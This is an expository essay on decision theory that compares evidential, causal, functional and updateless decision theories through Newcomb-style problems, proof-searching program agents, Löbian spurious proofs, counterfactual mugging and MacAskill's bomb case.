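The difference between the theories is easiest to see in a graph. MacDermott and colleagues use "mechanised" causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a second variable for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. With the mechanism behind the payoff left out, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
decision rule ----> predictor's method ----> forecast
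      |                                         |
      v                                         v
   decision -------------------------------> payoff
```

An arrow runs from the decision rule to the predictor's method because a reliable predictor makes different forecasts for agents with different rules. There is no arrow from the decision to the forecast.

| | What the theory varies | What happens to the forecast | Choice |
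|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The decision, as something observed | It changes, because the decision is evidence about the rule | One-box |
| CDT | The decision, cut off from the rule | It stays fixed | Two-box |
| FDT | The rule | It changes, because it is downstream of the rule | One-box |

The smoking lesion problem fits the same kind of graph, with arrows from the lesion to the decision rule and to cancer. An EDT agent treats its decision as evidence about whether it has the lesion, and therefore about its chance of cancer. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision and an FDT agent on the rule, but both are downstream of the lesion, so neither intervention changes the chance of cancer. An agent who intervenes on the rule can therefore consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in this one.

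MacDermott and colleagues present FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and the arrows in the causal diagram stand for logical dependence as well as physical causation. In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, the first change is enough to produce one-boxing. The second matters when two machines compile the same source code separately. If the arrows stand only for physical causation, changing the agent's rule means changing the compiled program on the agent's own machine, which does not affect the other machine. If they also stand for logical dependence, it means changing how that code compiles everywhere.

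The example is a prisoner's dilemma between agents with identical code, but the distinction between the physical and logical readings applies equally to a predictor who copies the source code and compiles it elsewhere. On the physical reading, the decision-maker is a single machine's compiled version of the algorithm. The agent can't affect the predictor's copy, so choosing a rule no longer favours one-boxing. The decision-maker is the algorithm itself only on the logical reading.

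The logical reading faces what MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. A randomised trial can show the effects of acts or of physical rules, but nobody has described an experiment that would show what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere at once.

### The algorithm and the person around it

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) think of agents as instances of a decision algorithm, combined with particular beliefs and goals. They hold that because you are free to choose, you control your algorithm, and therefore also what it does in a twin. Soares later described the relation differently in an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had found it almost magical that a person could control a distant copy.

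In the later account, Soares distinguishes the whole person from the small decision algorithm that the person runs. Someone deciding what to draw may use memories, moods and the feel of the wind. The same person facing two boxes may reduce the problem to a few numbers and compare them. Soares imagines a predictor, Omicron, who can't foresee the drawing but easily foresees the one-boxing. Omicron's forecast contained only the small calculation, not the whole person. Soares concludes that the box is full because the algorithm one-boxes, and finds it odd to credit the person at the boxes.

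He compares this to arithmetic. One person checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331 and bets accordingly. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes dividing by 7. It would be strange to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, even though it includes the step that settled it. A person is like the longer calculation. Similarly, the five-line program might be part of a larger program that also makes drawings from camera images. A predictor with only the five lines could forecast the choice of boxes but nothing else the larger program does.

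Carlsmith answered that he identifies with his full self. If a squid-like being ten light years away ran his decision algorithm, controlling it would still feel to him like controlling something else. Soares offered a more ordinary case, in which two people play a stag hunt. Both do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who expects the other to go after a hare should do the same. If both use the same simple reasoning and choose the stag, neither has controlled the other. If they then each had to draw a picture, with a bonus for matching, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on details that they don't share.

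Carlsmith then asked whether the person at least controls what the algorithm returns. Soares replied that the algorithm instead controls what he does. He follows a rule that selects the output with the highest utility, and no effort of his can give two-boxing the higher utility. The algorithm is part of him, so in that sense part of him does control its output. He made an exception for people who haven't settled on a decision theory. They draw on their temperament and on arguments they have just heard, so their decision algorithm includes much more of them, and Soares wouldn't object to saying that they determine its output.

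Both men thought this was partly a question of how one uses the word "you". But the distinction also affects how much a predictor has to know. A few lines of code may be enough to predict a settled one-boxer, while predicting someone who wavers may require something close to the complete copy that Aaronson described. Few people follow an explicit decision theory, so Soares's exception probably covers most human players, and the small algorithm describes programs better than people.

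### Is there a fact about which algorithm a machine runs?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where an ordinary one would not and omits it where an ordinary one would show it. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, which is a different algorithm from ordinary addition. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't favour either description.

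Whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm would then also depend on how one reads its symbols, and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one reading and two-boxing on another. If symbols could be read freely enough, some process in the US economy might also count as running the algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined making a different choice.

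Yudkowsky's earlier paper suggests an answer to the calculator case. It lets two computations share one variable in the graph when each one's output provably determines the other's, whether or not they follow the same steps. The ordinary calculator's 7336 therefore shares a variable with the foreign one's −7336, whatever the minus sign means. Now suppose the predictor's copy prints "two-box" exactly when the agent one-boxes, and the predictor, who knows this, puts the million in the box on reading "two-box". Relabelling the printout in this way doesn't change how the contents of the box depend on the agent's function.

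The economy is a harder case. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who defends FDT in comments on MacAskill's essay, concedes that a successful theory must rule out such accidental matches and that none yet does so satisfactorily. Yudkowsky uses the extra variable to represent uncertainty, which at least suggests a test, namely whether an observer could learn the result from the system without working it out. An observer can do this with a second calculator. To learn the agent's choice from the economy, an observer would need a table matching economic events to steps in the agent's reasoning. If the match is arbitrary, nobody could draw up that table without already knowing the choice. The observer would then learn nothing new from the economy, and it would need no arrow in the graph.

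This test makes the boundary of the algorithm depend partly on what an observer can work out. Demski is willing to accept some of that, because the probabilities in a decision problem are already subjective and, he says, the facts about what depends on what might be too. He admits that less indeterminacy would be better. He also argues that FDT isn't the only view that needs facts about computation. If whether a creature suffers depends on what its brain computes, there has to be a fact about what its brain computes. This argument will persuade only people who already think that suffering depends on computation.

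### How closely must the forecast follow the function?

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can flip when the predictor's method changes slightly. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that tends both to make people one-box and to put money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. He then adds an agent who looks at the process, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts in the money for that reason. Now there is a predictor, and FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. MacAskill describes a series of cases between these two, in which the agent only half understands what it is doing, or the process itself gradually becomes more like an agent. FDT's advice must switch somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

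Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has switches of this kind. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a tiny change can reverse their order. CDT's advice can also depend on a small physical detail. In Viger and colleagues' trap-door game, cutting one wire between the lid and the door would change CDT's advice from leaving the $1,000 to taking it.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the advantage of one-boxing changes gradually with the agent's confidence that the predictor has read its code. Let *d* be the amount by which the probability of a full box rises when the function's output changes from "two-box" to "one-box". One-boxing is better by *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so it is the better choice when *d* is above 0.001. If *d* is 0.0011, two-boxing costs the agent only $100 on average. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor has read its code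 and is therefore right 99% of the time, and a 99% chance that the forecast has nothing to do with its function. Then *d* is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, and one-boxing is better by $8,800.

But MacAskill's series concerns changes in the predictor, and the agent may know all about those changes. If a forecast either depends on the function or doesn't, *d* could jump from 0 to 0.98 at some point in the series, and the advantage of one-boxing would go from −$1,000 to $979,000. Demski's comparison with ordinary expected utility doesn't remove that jump, because removing it requires dependence to come in degrees.

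Yudkowsky points out that a predictor need not repeat the agent's computation step by step. When the young Gauss had to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw at once that the answer was 5050, without adding them one by one. A predictor might also simulate Andy in rooms with walls of every colour except that of the real room, and find that he one-boxes in 999 cases out of 1,000. The simulations are not exact copies, but the colour of the walls hardly matters to Andy's reasoning. For imperfect forecasts like this, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. This gives some reason to think that *d* shrinks gradually as the simulations get cruder, though he calls the solution somewhat ad hoc.

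In the series that begins with a lesion-like process, adding an agent shouldn't matter in itself. If the added agent merely follows an instruction to put in the money whenever the process is present, the money depends on the process and not on the decision function, and FDT still recommends two-boxing. If the added agent has to work out how someone influenced by the process would reason about the boxes, the forecast depends on what the function returns. An added agent that works out only part of that reasoning falls somewhere in between, and nobody has yet given a general way to measure where.

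MacAskill adds that most methods of prediction don't involve the agent's algorithm at all. The predictor may know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing, although its great attraction was supposed to be that it recommends one-boxing. Demski has some sympathy with this objection, and says that simple formal versions of FDT two-box more often than he would like. But he suggests that a prediction based on nationality might still depend a little on how the agent reasons. Perhaps one Scot in ten read the same fairy tale as a child, and it shapes how those readers reason about the boxes, so if one of them had reasoned differently, the others might have too. That may be too few people to change the predictor's view of Scots, in which case Demski is content for FDT to recommend two-boxing.

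MacAskill thinks this gives up too much, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. The argument that one-boxers end up richer does work for any accurate predictor, but the argument from the two calculators applies only when the predictor works out what the agent's function returns. A predictor who reads the source code does this. If the same program meets a predictor who bases the forecast on nationality, its function no longer determines the forecast, and FDT gives the same advice as CDT.

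## How can a program find its own decision in a model of the world?

In the diagrams for FDT, whoever sets the problem draws the arrows from the agent's function to the forecast and the choice. An agent given only a description of the world would have to find those connections itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that it would have to recognise its own algorithm even if the predictor's copy were in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to work out what would follow if its algorithm returned something else. Working this out requires a theory of counterfactual reasoning that does not yet exist, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

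### The world as a program that contains the agent

One way to make the question precise is to write both the agent and the world as programs. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, uses a world program that returns a payoff and runs the agent's program along the way. Call them U() and A(). The empty brackets mean that neither takes any input, so everything relevant is already in the code, and A() has the source code of both. With 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor looks like this:

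```
def U():
    forecast = A()
    box = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return box
    return box + 1000
```

The world program U() runs the agent A() twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice. A() has no input that could differ between the two runs, so both give the same answer.

The code of the world program U() already fixes its only possible output. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) asks how an agent A() could control such a program. The agent usually can't infer whether "A() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. Whatever follows from "A() = 1" is then also true, including facts about what U() returns.

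Nesov also considers a predictor that uses a different program, P(), which always gives the same answer as A() but need not resemble it in any other way:

```
def U():
    box = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return box
    return box + 1000
```

An agent that looked for its own name in this code and tried out each answer there would change A() and leave P() alone, as the dominance argument does, and take both boxes. To do better, it has to work out that P() and A() match. Nesov describes the agent as starting out "nowhere and everywhere", since part of its work is to discover which parts of the world its decision affects.

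### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's agent makes that discovery by proving theorems. It works in three steps:

1. Search through all proofs up to some fixed length for statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", where *a* is an action and *u* a payoff.
2. Find the highest payoff among the statements proved.
3. Return the action that goes with it.

The proofs can use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. For the first version of U(), both relevant proofs are short. If A() = 1, the forecast is 1, the box holds $1,000,000 and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the forecast is 2, the box is empty and U() returns 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets the million. It doesn't need to examine its own code, because the argument holds for any program in A()'s place. In the disguised version, it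 also needs a proof that P() and A() give the same answer. Yanofsky's result about comparing programs implies that no general method will find such a proof for every pair of programs.

Since the agent one-boxes, the premise "A() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic, "X implies Y" is true whenever X is false, so "A() = 2 implies U() = 5,000,000" is true. If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would two-box. But U() would then return 1,000, and the statement it had proved would be false. If the axioms are sound, the agent therefore cannot find such a proof.

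For the same reason, the agent can't prove that it won't two-box, except perhaps at the end of its search. If it found a proof of "A() is not 2", it could prove in another line or two that two-boxing yields the imaginary five million. An onlooker can prove that the agent one-boxes by running it and writing down each step, but that proof is too long for the agent's search to include because it describes the entire search.

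A program can have its full source code and still not know what it will do until it acts. This resembles the modest idea that Fernandes found in accounts of free choice, but here it follows from how the agent works. In the proofs, A() is also one unknown quantity that occurs in two places, like the decision function in FDT, but nobody has to tell the agent where those places are.

### Proofs that make themselves true

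A proof can also make an action look worse than it is. Suppose the agent finds a proof that one-boxing yields nothing, and two-boxes because of it. Then "A() = 1" is false, so "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" is true, and nothing the agent sees afterwards will contradict it. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

It is hard to believe that sound axioms could yield such a proof, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how they can. An agent may take $5 or $10, and the world returns whatever amount it takes. The agent first looks for a proof of this sentence, which we can call S: "Taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0." If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no proof and take the $10, but it takes the $5:

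1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. Taking the $5 then yields $5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, axioms that prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" also prove S itself.
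5. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it.

An agent in Newcomb's problem could fall into the same trap if it first looked for a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. It would find such a proof, take both boxes and get $1,000.

Slepnev's agent is safe from spurious proofs if its search is long enough to include the genuine proofs too. If it found both a spurious proof that one-boxing yields nothing and the genuine proof that it yields a million, the two would together imply that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent could then prove that one-boxing yields any sum at all, so it would one-box after all. But the programmer has to choose the length of the search without knowing what world the agent will face.

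Searching for proofs from shortest to longest works in simple worlds. Demski and Garrabrant warn that it can fail when someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way. The search may then find a spurious proof first, because a spurious proof can bypass the complications that a genuine one must follow. A predictor that hides its copy of the agent inside P() may complicate the code in this way.

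### A repair and its limit

Slepnev later proposed an agent that needs no fixed limit. It appears in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Search until there is a proof of some payoff for every action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one showing that the agent won't take some action. If there is one, take that action immediately.
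3. Otherwise, take the action with the best payoff from the first step.

In the middle step, the agent does whatever it has just proved that it won't do. The purpose is to keep such proofs from existing. Suppose the agent's first search found a spurious proof that one-boxing yields nothing. Any proof about U() has to quote U()'s code, so L is at least the length of that code. If L is 200 symbols, the next search covers proofs of up to 10^200 symbols, which is long enough to include the genuine proof that one-boxing yields a million. Together, the two proofs show that the agent doesn't one-box. On finding this, the agent one-boxes, so the axioms have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, the first search therefore can't have found the spurious proof.

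The repair fails if the genuine proof is too long for even the larger search. Slepnev thought that someone could probably construct a malicious problem of this kind, but had not found one. The guarantee also depends on how the programmer writes U(), and may not hold for another program that returns the same payoff. No physical computer could search 10^200 symbols' worth of proofs, so the agent defines a good decision but is not a practical design.

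An agent can use this method to find its own decision, but a predictor or designer can't rely on it to judge what some other program should have done. Soares and Fallenstein's version of the proof search starts with the best conceivable payoff, here $1,001,000, and looks for an action that provably leads to it. Suppose we apply it to the short program from earlier that only returns "one-box". That program provably never two-boxes, so there is a proof that if it two-boxed, it would get $1,001,000, and the search selects two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein make the point with a program that always picks the worst of three options. Their search gives sensible answers when A() is the search itself, because it then can't rule out any of its own actions in advance.

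### Schwarz's objections to impossible suppositions

FDT requires working out what would happen if the decision function returned a value that it doesn't return. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares explain too little about how to reason from a counterpossible, and he gives three reasons to think it can't be done in any familiar way.

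Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by *reductio ad absurdum*. They suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But this method can't show what would happen if the supposition were true, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The standard account of counterfactuals is no more helpful. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, illustrates it with whales, which presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true that whales would behave differently if they were fish, and also true that they would behave just as they do.

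The proof-searching agent avoids this objection, though with a drawback. It acts only on what it can prove, not on everything that follows from a false premise, and it can't prove which of its premises is false. Schwarz says in passing that the difference between truth and provability won't help FDT, but this agent depends on it. A comment on Slepnev's post explains why truth alone would be a useless guide. Suppose an adviser tells an agent that one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent relies on this advice and two-boxes, and both claims turn out to be true. The first claim is still flawed, because nobody could have derived it by tracing how the payoff depends on A().

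Slepnev's approach requires that the agent not know its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares allow an FDT agent to foresee that it will one-box and still consider what would happen if it didn't. Slepnev's agents can't do that, so Schwarz's objection still applies to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it.

Schwarz also worries that supposing a different output makes a person's probabilities incoherent. Someone who supposes that the function returns "two-box" presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function returns "one-box". The person is then certain of the axioms and also certain that one of their consequences is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem of Joyce's that derives causal decision theory from conditions on rational preference. Schwarz doubts it, because the theorem assumes that probabilities stay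 coherent when one supposes something.

The proof-searching agent avoids this problem only by doing without probabilities, so it can handle a predictor who is always right but not one who is right 99% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a version with probabilities would need a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics, and a rule for what happens when the agent conditions on an output with probability zero.

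Some incoherence of this kind seems harmless. The observer of the two calculators knew the rules of multiplication but gave each of two products a 50% chance, which also breaks the laws of probability as Schwarz states them. Calling that observer irrational for not having done the multiplication would be odd. But the observer was uncertain about a product nobody had worked out, whereas FDT supposes something the agent may know to be false, so the example doesn't answer Schwarz's doubt about Joyce's theorem.

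Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent occasionally pick each action at random, which gives every action a positive probability and lets the agent learn from experience what each one leads to. This might avoid impossible suppositions, but it suits Newcomb's problem poorly. If the predictor can't foresee the random picks, the agent is in effect running the randomised trial that MacDermott and colleagues associate with CDT, and it will learn to take both boxes.

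Schwarz also asks which of the function's other outputs stay fixed when we imagine changing one. Suppose FDT recommends one thing in Newcomb's problem and another in an unrelated problem. If we don't hold the second recommendation fixed when we imagine FDT recommending two-boxing, FDT might recommend two-boxing because of the benefits of doing something else in the other problem.

The question can't arise inside the small world of U(), because A() has no inputs and gives only one answer. Where P() is a separate program, it changes along with A() if the agent can prove that they match. This rule is definite but covers only provable connections. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen to a program that matches the agent 80% of the time, or to another agent that relies on a rough model of this one. They also ask which laws of logic fail when a function returns the wrong value, but are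 unsure whether that question is meaningful. Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019.

Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one: "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes in this problem." Such agents exist, so an agent can imagine being one without contradiction, and a predictor who reads code would foresee what that kind of agent does. This removes the mathematical difficulty, but the agent has to imagine being run by different code, and the suggestion doesn't specify which of the many two-boxing programs the agent should imagine.

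### When the agent can compute the forecast

So far the agent has had to choose without knowing the forecast. But an agent with the predictor's code and a fast enough computer can work out the forecast. Drescher proposed such a problem in 2010, called "agent simulates predictor".

The agent has far more computing power than the predictor. In the disguised version of U(), let P() spend a limited time looking for a proof that A() returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1 and the box gets the million. If it doesn't, it returns 2 and the box stays empty. The predictor has no time to run the agent, but it can still reason about it:

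1. The agent's search is long enough to run P() to the end, so the agent learns the forecast.
2. If the forecast is 1, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes.
3. If the forecast is 2, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing, so it takes both boxes.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the forecast is.

This argument is only a few lines long, so the predictor can complete it in the time available and leaves the box empty. The agent runs P(), sees that the forecast is 2, and takes both boxes for $1,000. An agent too slow to run P(), but able to prove that the forecast would match its choice, would have taken one box and received $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the agent with the extra computing power gets.

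The predictor's argument relies on the assumption that the agent's axioms are consistent. The agent can't prove this about its own axioms, so the predictor has stronger axioms in the version that Slepnev describes in the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*. If the agent instead has the stronger axioms and the predictor the longer search, the agent can prove that the forecast will match its choice without running the predictor, and it one-boxes. So the agent in Drescher's problem is harmed by learning the forecast first and then treating it as fixed.

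Drescher's predictor does respond to the agent's code. Given a short program that only returns "one-box", it would quickly find a proof and fill the box. This counts against defending the agent's two-boxing on the grounds that a predictor this weak hardly counts as one. That defense would work if P() were a single line that always returned 2, because one-boxing would then give up $1,000 for nothing.

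An agent could do better by deciding early, before it runs P(). It then also has to decide how long to think. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code for N steps and assumes that the agent will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that can prove things about its own running time may be able to finish in time if N is very large and has a short description. It can't if N is a 1,000-digit binary number with no pattern, because any proof about U() must then contain all 1,000 digits, and searching through every string of that length takes at least 2^1000 steps, which is more than N.

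Drescher's problem bears on when the decision happens. The mind-changing program in the discussion of Spohn showed that a predictor may have to follow an agent's code to its last line. Here the predictor stops sooner, because it needs to know only that the agent will compute the forecast and treat it as settled. By the time the agent compares its two options, only the $1,000 depends on the result. The agent loses the million earlier in its reasoning, when it treats the forecast as settled. That step may still come after the box is closed, since the agent may not start running until then.

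This gives Spohn part of what he wanted. The agent's choice was in effect settled before it weighed the options, and the predictor could tell. A causal decision theorist can reply that the final comparison is still correct, and that the agent is just unlucky that other programs can predict it from its code. But if the code includes a step that chooses whether to run P(), the agent has a real decision to make there, and more money depends on that decision than on the choice at the boxes. To get the million, the agent must settle on one-boxing before it knows the forecast, and its code must make it one-box even if the forecast is 2.

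## Does the agent choose one action or a whole policy?

An agent that would one-box even after learning of an unfavourable forecast has a rule for a situation it may never face. A predictor with the code can examine such rules directly. The five-line program takes an observation as its input but never uses it. Here is one that does:

```
def choose(observation):
    if observation == "full": return "one-box"
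    return "two-box"
```

The predictor runs this program with the input "full" to find out how it would respond to a full box. No box has to be full at the time, and the agent at the boxes may never receive that input.

### The million in plain view

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Drescher published in 2006, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before choosing. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would leave the $1,000 in the first box. Otherwise the second box stays empty.

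If the agent sees the million, a CDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows what is in the box and its choice gives it no further evidence. But a predictor who reads the code can foresee this reasoning, so at 99% accuracy CDT and EDT agents nearly always find the second box empty.

FDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see the million. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, the agent doesn't revise its probabilities when it sees the box. It uses the observation only to identify which of its function's outputs it is choosing, here the output for "full". It then works out what would follow from each possible output, starting from before the forecast. Let *q* be the chance that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box.

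- If the output for "full" is "one-box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the agent sees an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The total is $990,000 + $10*q*.
- If the output for "full" is "two-box", the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time and the agent gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it sees an empty box. The total is $10,010 + $990*q*.

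One-boxing is better by at least $979,010, whatever *q* is. A complete policy also needs an entry for the empty box, so there are four to compare:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

The three-line program above has the best of these policies.

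MacDermott and colleagues show that this result comes from what they call updatelessness, not from FDT's special notion of dependence. An updateless agent evaluates its decision rule instead of the act, and does so without taking the current observation into account. Both parts are necessary, since an agent that compared rules while taking the full box as given would still two-box. An updateless version of CDT, with only ordinary physical causes in its graph, also one-boxes here, while a version of FDT that takes the observation into account two-boxes. Whether the decision-maker chooses an act or a policy is therefore a separate question from whether it is a running instance or an algorithm.

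### What exactly does the predictor forecast?

Some versions of the transparent problem specify only that the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box, not what the agent is supposed to see when it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could then one-box only when the million is missing, which would make every forecast false. This agent is the "defier" that Viger and colleagues described.

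The three-line program causes the opposite problem. It one-boxes if the predictor fills the box and two-boxes if the predictor leaves it empty. Either forecast would come true, so the code gives the predictor no reason to prefer one to the other.

Drescher's wording solves the problem without banning the defier's policy, because the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to a full box. The defier would two-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The defier then one-boxes and gets nothing, but the forecast was still correct. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into the principle that an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision. If the agent sees the forecast before deciding, a forecast that depends on the decision creates a loop in the graph. Making the forecast depend on the rule avoids this, because the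 rule exists before the agent sees the forecast.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent with source code S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The agent regards the world as a program that runs S, as in Slepnev's later world program U(). If it is unsure which program the world is, it assigns a probability to each candidate. For each possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then picks the output with the best expected result. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies these estimates, but leaves open how it would work.

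The agent never revises the probabilities on its list. It can ignore any world where nothing depends on what S returns for X, because that world doesn't affect the comparison.

Dai applies the theory to a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The predictor asks nothing on tails, so the prize depends on how the agent would respond to an input it doesn't receive. If the predictor is always right, an agent whose code pays on heads ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one whose code refuses always ends up with $100. A UDT agent therefore pays on heads, even though it knows it will get nothing in return.

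An agent that never revises its probabilities can still learn, as Dai shows with an example of an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of balls drawn so far and gives the probability that the next ball is red. It is scored for accuracy, and it finds the response to each possible list that has the best average score. After one red ball, that response is 4/9, the same probability that ordinary updating gives.

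### Two numbered copies

Dai's original agent chooses only the output for the input it has received. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, a later review of the theory, Dai says the original proposal assumed that choosing this way would produce the best overall policy. Dai then found an apparent counterexample.

The predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

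Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input "1". That depends on what S returns on input "2", which nothing in the situation settles. Copy 2 has the same difficulty. Since both copies reason the same way, they may well choose the same letter and win nothing.

Dai's solution was to have the agent choose the whole table of inputs and outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states the revised procedure formally. Before looking at its input, X, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible function from inputs to outputs. It selects the best one, *f\**, and then returns *f\**(X). Of the four functions in the example, two give both copies the same letter and pay nothing, while the other two give them different letters and pay each copy $10. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, perhaps alphabetically, so they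 choose the same table, which assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Each copy then returns the letter listed for its own number.

The original agent would also choose correctly if it were given a belief that its answers on "1" and "2" will differ in a particular way, but then whoever supplied the belief would have coordinated the answers. Making one of the winning tables pay more wouldn't be enough for an agent that relies on proofs, as Slepnev's does, because it still couldn't prove what returning A on "1" was worth without knowing what it returned on "2".

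Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, but their paper uses the simpler version because the difference doesn't affect any of its cases. In the transparent problem, one-boxing when the box is full is better for every value of *q*, so the agent can choose that entry in its policy without deciding what to do when the box is empty. The numbered copies, however, can't choose their entries separately.

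### Parfit's hitchhiker

The transparent problem closely resembles a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift into the city if the agent will then withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

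Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent already knows it is safe, so it sees paying only as a loss. Both would refuse, and neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them in the desert. An agent whose policy is to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990 on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000 on average. The difference is $979,010, the same as between $990,010 and $11,000 in the transparent problem.

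Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that this is due to the presentation, which emphasizes money within reach in one story and death in the other. They also mention that refusing to pay betrays someone who has saved your life. This weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT, because a person may think that one should pay to keep the promise, or out of gratitude, without thinking that paying serves one's own interests.

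Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments for one-boxing in the transparent problem. First, both CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had warning, and they think that if a commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes' contents, although information is supposed never to harm a rational agent. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that what one should commit to can differ from what one should do.

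### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case where following the best policy is far worse for the agent than giving up $1,000. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and the agent will burn slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it wrote in a note that it had forecast Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

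CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 to take Right. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this recommendation violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will yield should take the best one.

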